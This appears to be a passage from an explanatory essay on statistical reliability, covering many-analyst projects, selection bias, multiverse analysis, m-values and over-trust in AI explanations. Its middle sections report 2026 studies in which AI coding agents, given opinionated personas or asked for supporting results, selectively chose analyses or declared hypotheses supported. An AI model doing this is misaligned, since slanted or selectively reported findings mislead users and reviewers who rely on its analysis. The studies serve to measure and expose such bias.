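Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the project tested several hypotheses rather than one. The teams could choose from at least two measures of immigration and six policy areas, and immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers start with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable. Engzell is right that the hypothesis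 was vague, but that probably isn't the main reason for the spread in results, because the policy area and the measure of immigration were among the decisions that explained so little of it.

*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a similar project in brain imaging, where 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one dataset and no two teams prepared the images in the same way. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave the referee data to AI analysts, which are language models that write and run analysis code and report a conclusion. The results again varied widely.

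Nobody knows the true answers to these questions, so we can't tell from the projects how many of the results were false. But an ordinary paper contains only one team's analysis. If journals had accepted only significant results, readers would have seen 20 studies of referees with the same conclusion.

### Why the winning estimate is too high

Selecting results also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a tutoring scheme raises exam marks by 2 points, and 20 small trials each measure this with a standard error of 2 points, meaning that each estimate typically misses the true effect by about that much. None of the trials is biased, and the average of all 20 will be close to 2. But the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 5.7 on average, because it usually comes from a trial where luck pushed the result up. The best of Bailey and colleagues' worthless trading strategies looked profitable for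 the same reason.

A significance threshold has a similar effect even if nobody selects the best result. With a standard error of 2, an estimate has to reach 3.9 points to be significant at the 5% level, so an estimate equal to the true effect of 2 points can't be significant. On average, about three of the 20 trials will be significant, with a mean estimate of 5.0, two and a half times the true effect. Trials with 16 times as many pupils would have a standard error of 0.5. About 98% would be significant, with a mean estimate of 2.03.

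Durante and colleagues' study of voting may be a real example. They reported differences of around 20 percentage points in women's voting intentions between phases of the menstrual cycle. Gelman and Loken find this implausible, because polls show that very few people change their voting intention during a presidential campaign. Because the study was small and its measurements were noisy, almost any statistically significant effect it found would have been implausibly large.

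If the 20 trials had tested different schemes, choosing the best performer would still make sense, but its result would need shrinking towards the average. When the true effects and the errors both follow bell-shaped normal distributions,

best guess = average + V / (V + E) × (estimate − average)

where V is the variance of the true effects and E is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a scheme that scores 6 points above average is probably about 3 points better than average. If E is nine times as large as V, it is probably only 0.6 points better. In practice V is often hard to know, but a reader who takes the 6 points at face value is assuming that the errors are zero.

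### Exploring and labelling

Gelman and Loken worry that strict rules about testing might forbid the way many discoveries happen. They say they could never have written down their own most important hypotheses before looking at the data. They imagine a researcher who finds a pattern only for pink clothing and argues that a paper should report what she found, even if she had expected something else. They sympathize with her, but she can then no longer claim that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

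Readers therefore need to know which results came from exploring. An exploratory result is a lead to follow up, and its p-value doesn't have the usual meaning. A confirmatory result comes from an analysis the researcher settled on before she could know the outcome. Preregistration, a time-stamped public record of the plan, lets others verify this.

Simmons and colleagues accept exploration on similar terms. They say researchers should either label it as exploration and disclose every variable, condition and exclusion, or repeat the study with exactly the same design and analysis. A "conceptual" replication, which tests the same idea in a different way, is not enough because the researcher can choose a new outcome and a new pair of groups each time, as Simmons and colleagues did in their own song experiments.

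Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, statistically significant relationship between political attitudes and perception. Before publishing it, they collected a large new sample and fixed the analysis in advance. If their first estimate was right, the new study had more than a 99% chance of detecting the effect, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59). Luck may have inflated the first estimate, in which case the new study's real chance of detecting an effect was much lower than 99%.

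Researchers who study wars or financial crises can't collect a new sample on demand. Gelman and Loken advise them to analyse all the relevant comparisons together instead of picking out the significant ones, though they admit this is hard to do well. A pattern found in past financial crises may have to remain exploratory until another crisis occurs.

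## Do AI analysts reach the conclusion they are steered towards?

The many-analyst projects needed dozens of teams and months of work to show how much defensible choices in an analysis can change its result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that an AI analyst can fit a hundred statistical models to a dataset in about 15 minutes for $1.68. A user with a favourite hypothesis can therefore search for an analysis that supports it almost for free, and may not notice if the AI does this for her.

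Four studies from 2026 tested whether the user's prompt determines the conclusion of an AI's analysis. All four found that users can often get the conclusion they want by asking for it, but their results differ on whether telling the AI what to believe is enough.

### Agents with opinions

Miao and colleagues used AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, as analysts. Most experiments used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agents received data on four disputed questions: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

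For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing personas, or short descriptions of a scientist with strong views, and gave each persona to 20 agents. On immigration, one scientist wanted much tougher laws and thought immigration undermines support for welfare, while the other wanted looser laws and thought it doesn't. Both prompts asked for a rigorous analysis, and neither asked for a particular result. Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten models, reviewed all its results so far and decided what to try next. At the end it had to choose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

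The immigration data came from the surveys that Breznau and colleagues had given to 73 human teams. Forty-two of those teams had leaned one way or the other beforehand. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point, and the two camps' average estimates were 2.8 percentage points apart. The two camps of agents were 2.0 points apart, which Miao and colleagues put at 72% of the human gap. On the other three questions, the agents' results also differed in the direction of their personas.

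The human gap is compatible with the earlier finding that researchers' beliefs explained little of the variation between teams, because two groups can differ on average while most of the variation lies within each group.

Nobody knows the true effect of immigration in the real data, so the researchers also ran a null test. They randomly shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that Norway in 1996 might receive the figures for Spain in 2016. Any remaining link between immigration and attitudes was due to chance. The two camps of agents still reported results 0.008 apart, so at least one camp was reporting, on average, an effect that did not exist.

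The agents also sounded more certain than the humans. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The average z-statistic differed by 0.6 between the two human camps and by 5.7 between the two camps of agents.

### How a belief becomes a result

Miao and colleagues traced the gap using the agents' logs of every model they fitted. The two camps got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened over the next nine rounds as the camps tried different kinds of model, which the researchers call exploration. It widened again when the agents chose main findings that suited their personas better than the average model from their tenth round did, which the researchers call selection. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions.

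The agents' choice between two measures of immigration is a clear example of exploration. The stock of immigrants is the share of residents born abroad, and the flow is net migration. In the table, a positive result means more immigration goes with more support for welfare. An odds ratio above 1 means either that the measure makes a positive result more likely or that the pro-immigration agents used it more than the anti-immigration agents did.

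| Measure of immigration | Odds ratio for a positive result | Odds ratio for use by pro-immigration agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Flow | 5.3 | 2.2 |

Both measures are defensible. But after a round or two, an agent had seen which conclusion each measure supported, and each group of agents tended to return to the measure that supported its side. The agents could exploit only chance patterns in the shuffled data, which is probably why the gap was smaller there.

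The agents' notes are harder to interpret than these totals. Two agents with opposite personas fitted nearly the same simple model and found a small negative association. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and decided to compare each country with itself over time. That comparison is a standard precaution, and across all the agents' models it made a positive result slightly less likely, so on average it would have worked against the agent's own persona. But the decision also resembles motivated reasoning, in which people look hardest at unwelcome evidence. One agent's reasoning therefore doesn't show whether it was biased or careful, and the pattern becomes visible only across many runs.

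### What the reviewers could see

A different AI, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reviewed the 160 final reports and passed 137 of them, or 86%. Miao and colleagues left the other 23 out of their results, so the gap doesn't come from analyses that Codex rejected. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the reports, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had written them. In 31 of the 40 cases, or 78%, a majority of the reviewers passed the report.

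The reviewers applied a fairly lenient standard. They were told to fail a report only for an error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate, and not to treat a different defensible choice as a mistake. Before the review, another agent had also corrected faulty calculations of uncertainty.

The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%, which is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the AI passes 86% of reports at random and the human majority passes 78% at random. They will then agree on

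0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 = 0.70

or 70% of them, by luck alone. Miao and colleagues prefer a measure of agreement that copes better with high pass rates, and on that measure they call the agreement moderate. Either way, the AI's verdict on a single report seems a weak guide to what a human expert would decide.

Stricter reviewers would still have missed the main problem, because reviewers saw a summary of only one model, with its outcome, sample, control variables and method. That is roughly what a reader gets from a published paper. Like the tipster's victim, they did not see what had been left out, which here was the 99 models the agent had passed over.

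### Asking for a result

Bertran and colleagues compared prompts that state an expectation with prompts that ask for a result. Besides the data on football referees, they used American election surveys and a randomized trial of AI help for programmers. The hypothesis for the surveys was that people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology, and the hypothesis for the trial was that AI help makes programmers slower. They tested four language models, two versions of Claude and two Qwen models, and told each AI analyst exactly which quantity to estimate.

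The first prompt was neutral, the second described the hypothesis as plausible, and the third described it as implausible. The fourth asked the analyst to find analyses that supported the hypothesis while staying within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. Another AI audited all 4,946 runs by reading the full record of each, and 3,303 (67%) passed.

Compared with the prompt that called the hypothesis implausible, the p-hacking prompt raised the share of analysts who declared the hypothesis supported by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. The audit rejected 57% of runs with the p-hacking prompt and 23% of those with the neutral one, which narrowed the differences in support but did not eliminate them. Whether the prompt called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. According to Miao and colleagues,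 *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026) by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues similarly found that explicit prompting could push agents into inflating their estimates, but a hint about the expected direction produced only modest shifts.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, returned to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times with each of three prompts, using newer models than Miao and colleagues had. The second prompt told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The third told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

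| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| States a belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had no detectable effect on the verdicts, and the average estimate barely changed for either agent. Asking for supporting results raised support from 10% to 90% for Claude Code but had little effect on Codex.

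Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its verdicts. On average, 18.7% of the estimates in a run were significantly negative with the neutral prompt and 26.0% with the request for support, a difference well within the uncertainty. The verdicts could still change because a typical run produced dozens of estimates, and the agent had to decide whether together they supported the hypothesis. Its plan contained a rule for deciding this in 11 of the 20 runs with the neutral prompt, but in only 8 of the 20 with the request for support. One such rule counted the hypothesis as supported only if at least four of six outcomes showed a significant fall. The agent quoted a rule from its plan in 10 conclusions with the neutral prompt and 2 with the request for support. In at least 10 of the 12 runs that had the request for support but no rule, it declared the hypothesis supported.

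In one run, Claude Code adopted a rule after seeing the results, and declared support because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the expected direction. The estimates came from overlapping survey data, so a single quirk in the data could have pushed most of them the same way. The count is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, in which case it would be strong.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lay in the interpretation, not the estimation. This partly reflects what they measured, the spread of all the estimates in a run. That spread stays the same if an agent fits the same 50 models as before but bases its conclusion on the most favourable one. Bertran and colleagues instead recorded the p-value of each analyst's main test. With the prompts that sought confirmation, these p-values were lower for the referees and the programming trial, but barely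 lower for television news.

### Why do the studies disagree about beliefs?

A stated belief changed the results a lot in one study and little or not detectably in the others. None of the studies was designed to explain this difference, so the possible causes below are inferences from how each study worked.

The choice of language model doesn't explain the differing results well. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Claude Code and Codex. Bertran and colleagues used somewhat older Claude models and Alizadeh and colleagues used newer ones, and neither group found much effect. However, the model clearly matters when a user asks outright for support, because Claude Code complied and Codex mostly didn't.

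The wording of the prompts is a more plausible explanation. Miao and colleagues describe their personas as stating only a belief, but the prompts also told the agent to trust its own judgment about which findings were most credible, and told the pro-immigration persona to "approach empirical analysis from this perspective". Each of the ten rounds then began with the instruction "Recall your perspective on this research question." This comes fairly close to asking for a slanted analysis. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief in the opening sentence of their prompt, and Bertran and colleagues described only how plausible the hypothesis was.

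The ten rounds probably matter too. Miao and colleagues' agents had to build up 100 models, look at the results and keep one. In the first round, before the agents had seen any results, there was almost no gap, which is close to what Alizadeh and colleagues found. Bertran and colleagues also required their analysts to report one main result, so that requirement can't be the whole explanation, but their analysts didn't have to collect 100 candidates first. The most likely cause is the combination of a long list of results, repeated reminders of a point of view and a single choice at the end.

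The studies also made different comparisons. Miao and colleagues compared agents pushed in opposite directions, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents pushed one way with agents that were not pushed, which should produce a smaller gap. The direction of the push may have shrunk that gap further. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, 71% of the acceptable models gave a negative estimate, so an agent that expected a negative effect could often report one without departing far from the usual result.

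Alizadeh and colleagues could also have missed a moderate effect, because they had only 20 runs per prompt. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and 5 of 20 with the belief prompt. The belief prompt would have needed 9 of 20 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The results are compatible with no effect and with a fairly important one.

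Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating Miao and colleagues' experiment without the reminders, and then with one round instead of ten. Until they do, the best guess is that a user who mentions her hypothesis once and accepts the first analysis is less likely to get a skewed result than one who keeps asking the AI to refine it. The second user may get the conclusion she hoped for even if she never asked for it.

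### Running all the analyses

Publishing every result is an obvious remedy if the danger is that someone picks one out of many. A multiverse analysis runs all or many of the defensible analyses of a question and reports the full spread of results.

Suppose a school wants to know whether a homework app raised its pupils' marks. The analyst can look at maths, reading, writing, science or the average of the four. She can include or exclude pupils who joined during the year, adjust for last year's marks or not, and compare the pupils with last year's class or with a neighbouring school. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 analyses. If the results run from −2 to +6 marks and most lie between 0 and 3, a reader who sees all 40 will conclude that the app may help a little. Reporting only the +6 will mislead readers, even if nothing is wrong with that analysis.

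Until recently, someone doing a multiverse analysis had to list the choices and write the code by hand. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica (2026) writes that it is now trivial to turn any paper into a multiverse analysis. A user can ask Claude Code to reproduce the paper's analysis, then name the variations she wants or let it suggest them.

Miao and colleagues obtained a multiverse almost as a by-product, because their agents had logged every model. Adding a third group of 20 agents with a neutral persona brought the total to about 6,000 models of the immigration question, of which 4,392 passed the quality checks. The estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, with a median of −0.0017.

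The researchers then trained a program to predict the sign of each estimate from a description of the model, without seeing the result. Given a random pair of models, one with a positive estimate and one with a negative, the program would rank them correctly about 92% of the time. An analyst who knows the field that well could choose a model likely to give the sign she wants without trying many, so a log of everything she ran would not reveal what she had done.

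A multiverse also depends on who decides which analyses are defensible. Adding many variations of one poor analysis makes it look popular, and leaving out an awkward choice hides the disagreement it would have caused. Some of the spread may come from analyses that answer different questions. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares. If the fund's price rises, dollar volume can go up while share volume goes down, and both answers are correct.

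### The m-value

A reader with one published claim may want to know where it falls within the multiverse. The m-value, introduced by Miao and colleagues, is the estimated probability that a defensible analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. To calculate it, find the share of analyses with a result at or below the claim and the share with a result at or above it. Then take the smaller share and double it:

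m = 2 × min(share at or below the claim, share at or above the claim)

The doubling allows for claims that are extreme in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value. If a report on the homework app claims +6 marks, and one of the 40 analyses gives +6 or more, the smaller share is 1/40 and m is 0.05. If the report claims +2 marks, and 14 of the 40 analyses give +2 or more, m is 0.70.

A p-value is based on what the same analysis could have shown with other data, and an m-value on what other analyses could have shown with the same data. When both are small, the result depends on an unusual choice of analysis, even though it is unlikely to be chance if that analysis was fixed beforehand.

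A claim with a large m-value can still be false. If the school hired better teachers in the month it introduced the app, all 40 analyses might be too favourable to the app, and a claim in the middle of them would still have a large m-value. A claim with a small m-value can also be true, because the unusual analysis may be the only one that accounts for the new teachers.

Miao and colleagues propose estimating m-values with Agentic Bootstrap. It produces many new analyses to see how much a result varies, much as an ordinary bootstrap draws many new samples from a dataset. A language model reads the question and writes personas with opposing views, plus a neutral one. Several agents then work with each persona and log every statistical model they fit. Other agents criticize and repair these models, and an independent reviewer throws out those with serious errors. The surviving models form the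 reference set, and anyone can count how many are at least as extreme as a published claim. For the immigration question, 60 runs at $1.68 each cost about $100.

Miao and colleagues applied this to 897 analyses by the 42 human teams, using z-statistics. They found that 13.5% of the analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the human analyses had been random draws from the agents' reference set, and 1.8% had an m-value below 0.01. One anti-immigration analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2, which looks overwhelming by itself, and an m-value of 0.03.

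Significant results are more likely to be extreme, so the researchers also compared only the analyses that were significant at the 5% level. Among these, 40% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

### Are the agents a fair comparison?

That interpretation requires the agents' models to be a fair sample of what careful researchers might have done, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are. The quality checks removed more than a quarter of the agents' models and repaired others, while the 897 human analyses were not filtered this way. A human team that understated its uncertainty would have reported a z-statistic that was too large, so it could have landed in the extreme tail through an ordinary mistake rather than selection.

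Another difference is that the reference set includes everything the agents tried, under instructions to vary their outcomes, samples and methods widely, while the human set includes only what the teams chose to report. Researchers normally report the analyses they consider best, so their reports shouldn't look like random draws from everything they could have tried. The 897 human analyses also aren't independent, since each team contributed about 21 on average. A single team that reported many variations of an unusual method could account for a noticeable part of the 13.5%.

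Miao and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the reference set is reasonable. About 80% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents also used, though model type is only one of the seven kinds of choice the agents could vary. The researchers also rebuilt the reference set with Codex in place of Claude Code. For 93% of the human analyses, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05. So the m-value doesn't depend much on which of the two agents produced the reference set, but the agents may share habits that people don't have.

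Alizadeh and colleagues found signs of such habits, although they used newer AI models. They scored how similar pairs of analyses were across 174 decisions, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The median score was 0.55 between Claude Code and Codex, compared with 0.45 between Codex and human teams and 0.38 between Claude Code and human teams. In its main analyses, Claude Code usually put the stock and the flow of immigrants into the same statistical model, which none of the 342 human-built models they sampled did. An analysis that is ordinary for people could therefore look extreme when compared with the agents' analyses.

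The m-value can also miss selective reporting. In the immigration data, the middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics runs from −5.3 to 2.9. Suppose one researcher searches for a negative effect and reports a z-statistic of −4, which has a p-value of about 0.00006, while an opponent searches for a positive effect and reports 2.5. Both have m-values above 0.05. The range is more informative here than either m-value because it shows that these data can support opposite conclusions.

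The AI analysts' models are easier to defend as a check on one published analysis than as a stand-in for all researchers. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts the written method of one human team from the referee project and let them depart from it where necessary. The new estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so at least for that team, the details missing from the written method had made little difference to the result.

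## Why is a fluent technical explanation hard to check?

In Miao and colleagues' experiment, AI agents picked each report's main finding from 100 models, yet statistically trained reviewers passed most of the reports. A reader without that training will probably overestimate how well she has understood a technical explanation. Even if she knows that she hasn't understood it, a proper check may take as much work as the original analysis. A warning to be careful might reduce her overconfidence, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking.

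### Feeling that you understand

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way everyday objects work, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study by Rozenblit and Keil (2002) in which people rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 items such as zippers and can openers worked. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before.

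The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. People notice that they don't know a capital as soon as they try to name it, but they can use a zipper every day without noticing that they can't say what the slider does to the teeth. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works. Similarly, a manager who knows that a statistical adjustment for age is meant to make a comparison fairer may feel that she understands the adjustment.

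*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people may feel they already know whatever they could get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that this illusion will grow as answers become easier to get. The experiments with zippers don't test that prediction.

### Brain scans and invented words

Reading someone else's explanation can also create a false sense of understanding. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues showed people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. Some explanations were good, and others were circular, only restating the finding. Half of each kind also contained irrelevant neuroscience.

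One of the findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to the point of view of someone who might not know it. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The neuroscience versions added that brain scans trace the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, additions like this were irrelevant mainly because they restated information from the description in terms of the brain.

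*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the results. Adding neuroscience raised ratings of circular explanations among 81 novices and 22 students of cognitive neuroscience, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added. All three groups still preferred good explanations to circular ones.

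Later studies support a smaller effect than the original paper's reputation suggests. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 people found a mild effect among laypeople. Over 15 years, Väth and colleagues had 887 biology and biochemistry students rate the example above on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the circular one's, from −0.04 to 0.07. This was only one example, and ratings varied a lot from year to year. In their preregistered online study of 430 people, with 18 examples, neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. People at every level of expertise rated good explanations higher than bad ones, but the difference was surprisingly small.

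Follow-up work described in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* found that the neuroscience effect didn't depend on jargon. But jargon can have an effect of its own, and Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) investigated when and why in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, using nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular answer was that crushing candy can produce visible light. Another version added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Light always takes that form, so a reader who looks up "electromagnetic waves" learns nothing about candy.

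Adding jargon to circular explanations raised satisfaction by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. It made no detectable difference to explanations that described a mechanism, and replacing ordinary words in them with jargon made them less satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a plain circular explanation, but assume that unfamiliar technical terms fill it. When asked directly, people reported fewer gaps in the versions with jargon. The effect also appeared with invented jargon, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis" in an explanation of landfill gases, which could not have helped anyone understand the mechanism better.

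Asking people to explain the phenomenon themselves reduced the effect. Before they tried, they rated circular explanations with jargon about 1.1 points higher than those without it. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.5 points. The effect shrank similarly when people tried to answer a follow-up question that they could have answered only with a more complete explanation.

Cruz and Lombrozo don't consider the readers irrational, since a layperson may reasonably treat a technical term as a placeholder for something that experts understand. In some of the experiments, jargon made people more willing to consult an expert. But the placeholder is useful only if someone could explain what it stands for, and a reader can't tell from the term alone whether anyone could. The experiments measured how people rated short texts on a few topics, not what they did afterwards.

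Explaining something yourself is a good test of whether you understand it, but a much weaker test of whether the explanation is true, because you can fully understand a false explanation and restate it easily.

### When an AI explains its answers

Language models usually explain their answers, probably because people tend to prefer longer replies. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these explanations affect readers in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a reply from a fictional AI called Theta, and they weren't told that it was wrong half the time. Some replies included an explanation, links to sources, or both. To get explanations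 for wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct.

| Theta's reply | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The overall level of agreement is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the rows are still comparable. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came alone, 65% of people wrote one, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

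Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, 37% of people who opened a source gave the correct answer, compared with 24% of those who had sources but didn't open them. Opening a source may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may be more likely to click. And 63% of those who opened one still gave the wrong answer. The sources in this experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which readers can't take for granted.

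Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil put its share of South America's population at more than two thirds, then listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share just under half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so these three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

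### Arguments for and against

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used problems that participants could follow but mostly couldn't solve. High-school graduates each judged eight answers by the language model DeepSeek R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

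There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the model's answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produced while working on the problem, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth saw an explanation written afterwards by a model told to explain why the answer was correct, even if it was wrong. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

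Half of the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. This gives

wrong answers accepted = 100% + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For the group that saw only answers, that is 100 + 60.9 − 2 × 53.8 = 53.3%. The table shows the result of the same calculation for every group.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
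|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, accuracy was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and the reasoning trace did as well as the two-sided explanation. The group with no explanation also had the highest rate of false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, at 47%. These results are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative".

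The two-sided arguments mainly made people more cautious. With them, people accepted wrong answers about 8 percentage points less often than with the reasoning trace, but also accepted right answers about 8 points less often. When half the answers are wrong, that is an improvement only if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. This is often true of a medical dose or a bridge design, and less often of a restaurant recommendation.

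All of these differences could be due to chance. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the largest gap, between 58% and 47%, has a standard error of about 7 points and isn't significant at the 5% level. The real uncertainty is probably larger because each person made four of those judgements.

How helpful participants found an explanation was a poor guide to whether they were right. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. This was a higher share than for any other kind, although a model had written these explanations after the answer was reached. People who found a reasoning trace helpful accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time, compared with 36% and 67% for people who didn't find it helpful.

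### A flaw that careful reading can't find

The contradiction about Brazil was visible in the text. Many flaws aren't, as an invented example shows. A company asks an AI analyst whether its mentoring programme works and gets this reply:

> Of the 1,000 people hired in January, 400 joined the mentoring programme. Only 10% of them left within the year, compared with 40% of the other 600. The difference is highly significant (p < 0.001) and persists after adjustment for age, salary and department. Mentoring embeds new employees in informal knowledge networks, which strengthens organizational commitment and reduces voluntary attrition.

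The mentoring programme had no effect, even though the figures are all correct. Forty of the 400 people with mentors left, compared with 240 of the other 600, and chance would almost never produce so large a gap. A reader can look up "voluntary attrition", restate the argument in her own words and find no contradiction.

It began in July. By then 200 of the new employees had left, but the reply counts them as people who didn't join.

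| | Joined the programme | Did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Hired in January | 400 | 600 |
| Left before July | 0 | 200 |
| Still employed in July | 400 | 400 |
| Left between July and December | 40 | 40 |

From July onwards, 10% of each group left. People who joined in July can't have left before July, and medical researchers call the mistake of overlooking this "immortal time bias".

To find the flaw, a reader has to know about this kind of mistake or happen to wonder when people joined. She then needs everyone's joining and leaving dates, which aren't in the reply, and has to count again from July, which means redoing most of the analysis. Recalculating the p-value wouldn't reveal the flaw, and neither would data on next year's employees. Early leavers would again miss the programme and the same gap would appear, so the gap is a signal even though the explanation for it is wrong.

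Once someone finds the flaw, a colleague can confirm it from the table in under a minute. If the analyst had included the table in its reply, an attentive reader might have noticed the zero in the second row and asked about it.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations help when they make an AI's mistakes easy to see. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the experiments. Online workers had to find the exit of a maze with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also got turn-by-turn directions or a picture with the AI's route drawn on it. In the clearest picture, the route changed from red to blue where it went through a wall.

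The written directions didn't reduce overreliance (accepting the AI's wrong answers) at any level of difficulty. Following them took about as much effort as solving the maze. The pictures did reduce overreliance, especially in the hardest mazes and when the colour changed at the wall. In easy mazes no explanation made a difference, since people could find the exit as easily themselves.

A simple calculation shows why people might behave like this. If a check always finds a mistake, it is worth doing when

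chance of a mistake × cost of accepting it > cost of the check

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and accepting a wrong one wastes 200 minutes of later work. Accepting answers unchecked then wastes an average of 20 minutes per answer, so a 2-minute check is worth doing but a 60-minute check isn't. If a mistake wasted 1,000 minutes, the average loss would be 100 minutes, and even the 60-minute check would be worth doing. Similarly, when Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a bonus for correct solutions, people relied less on wrong answers the more they stood to gain.

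A reader can sensibly skip a check that takes a lot of work and still end up with a false belief, so people who accept an explanation without checking it are not always lazy or gullible. They make a mistake when they treat the explanation as if they had checked it.

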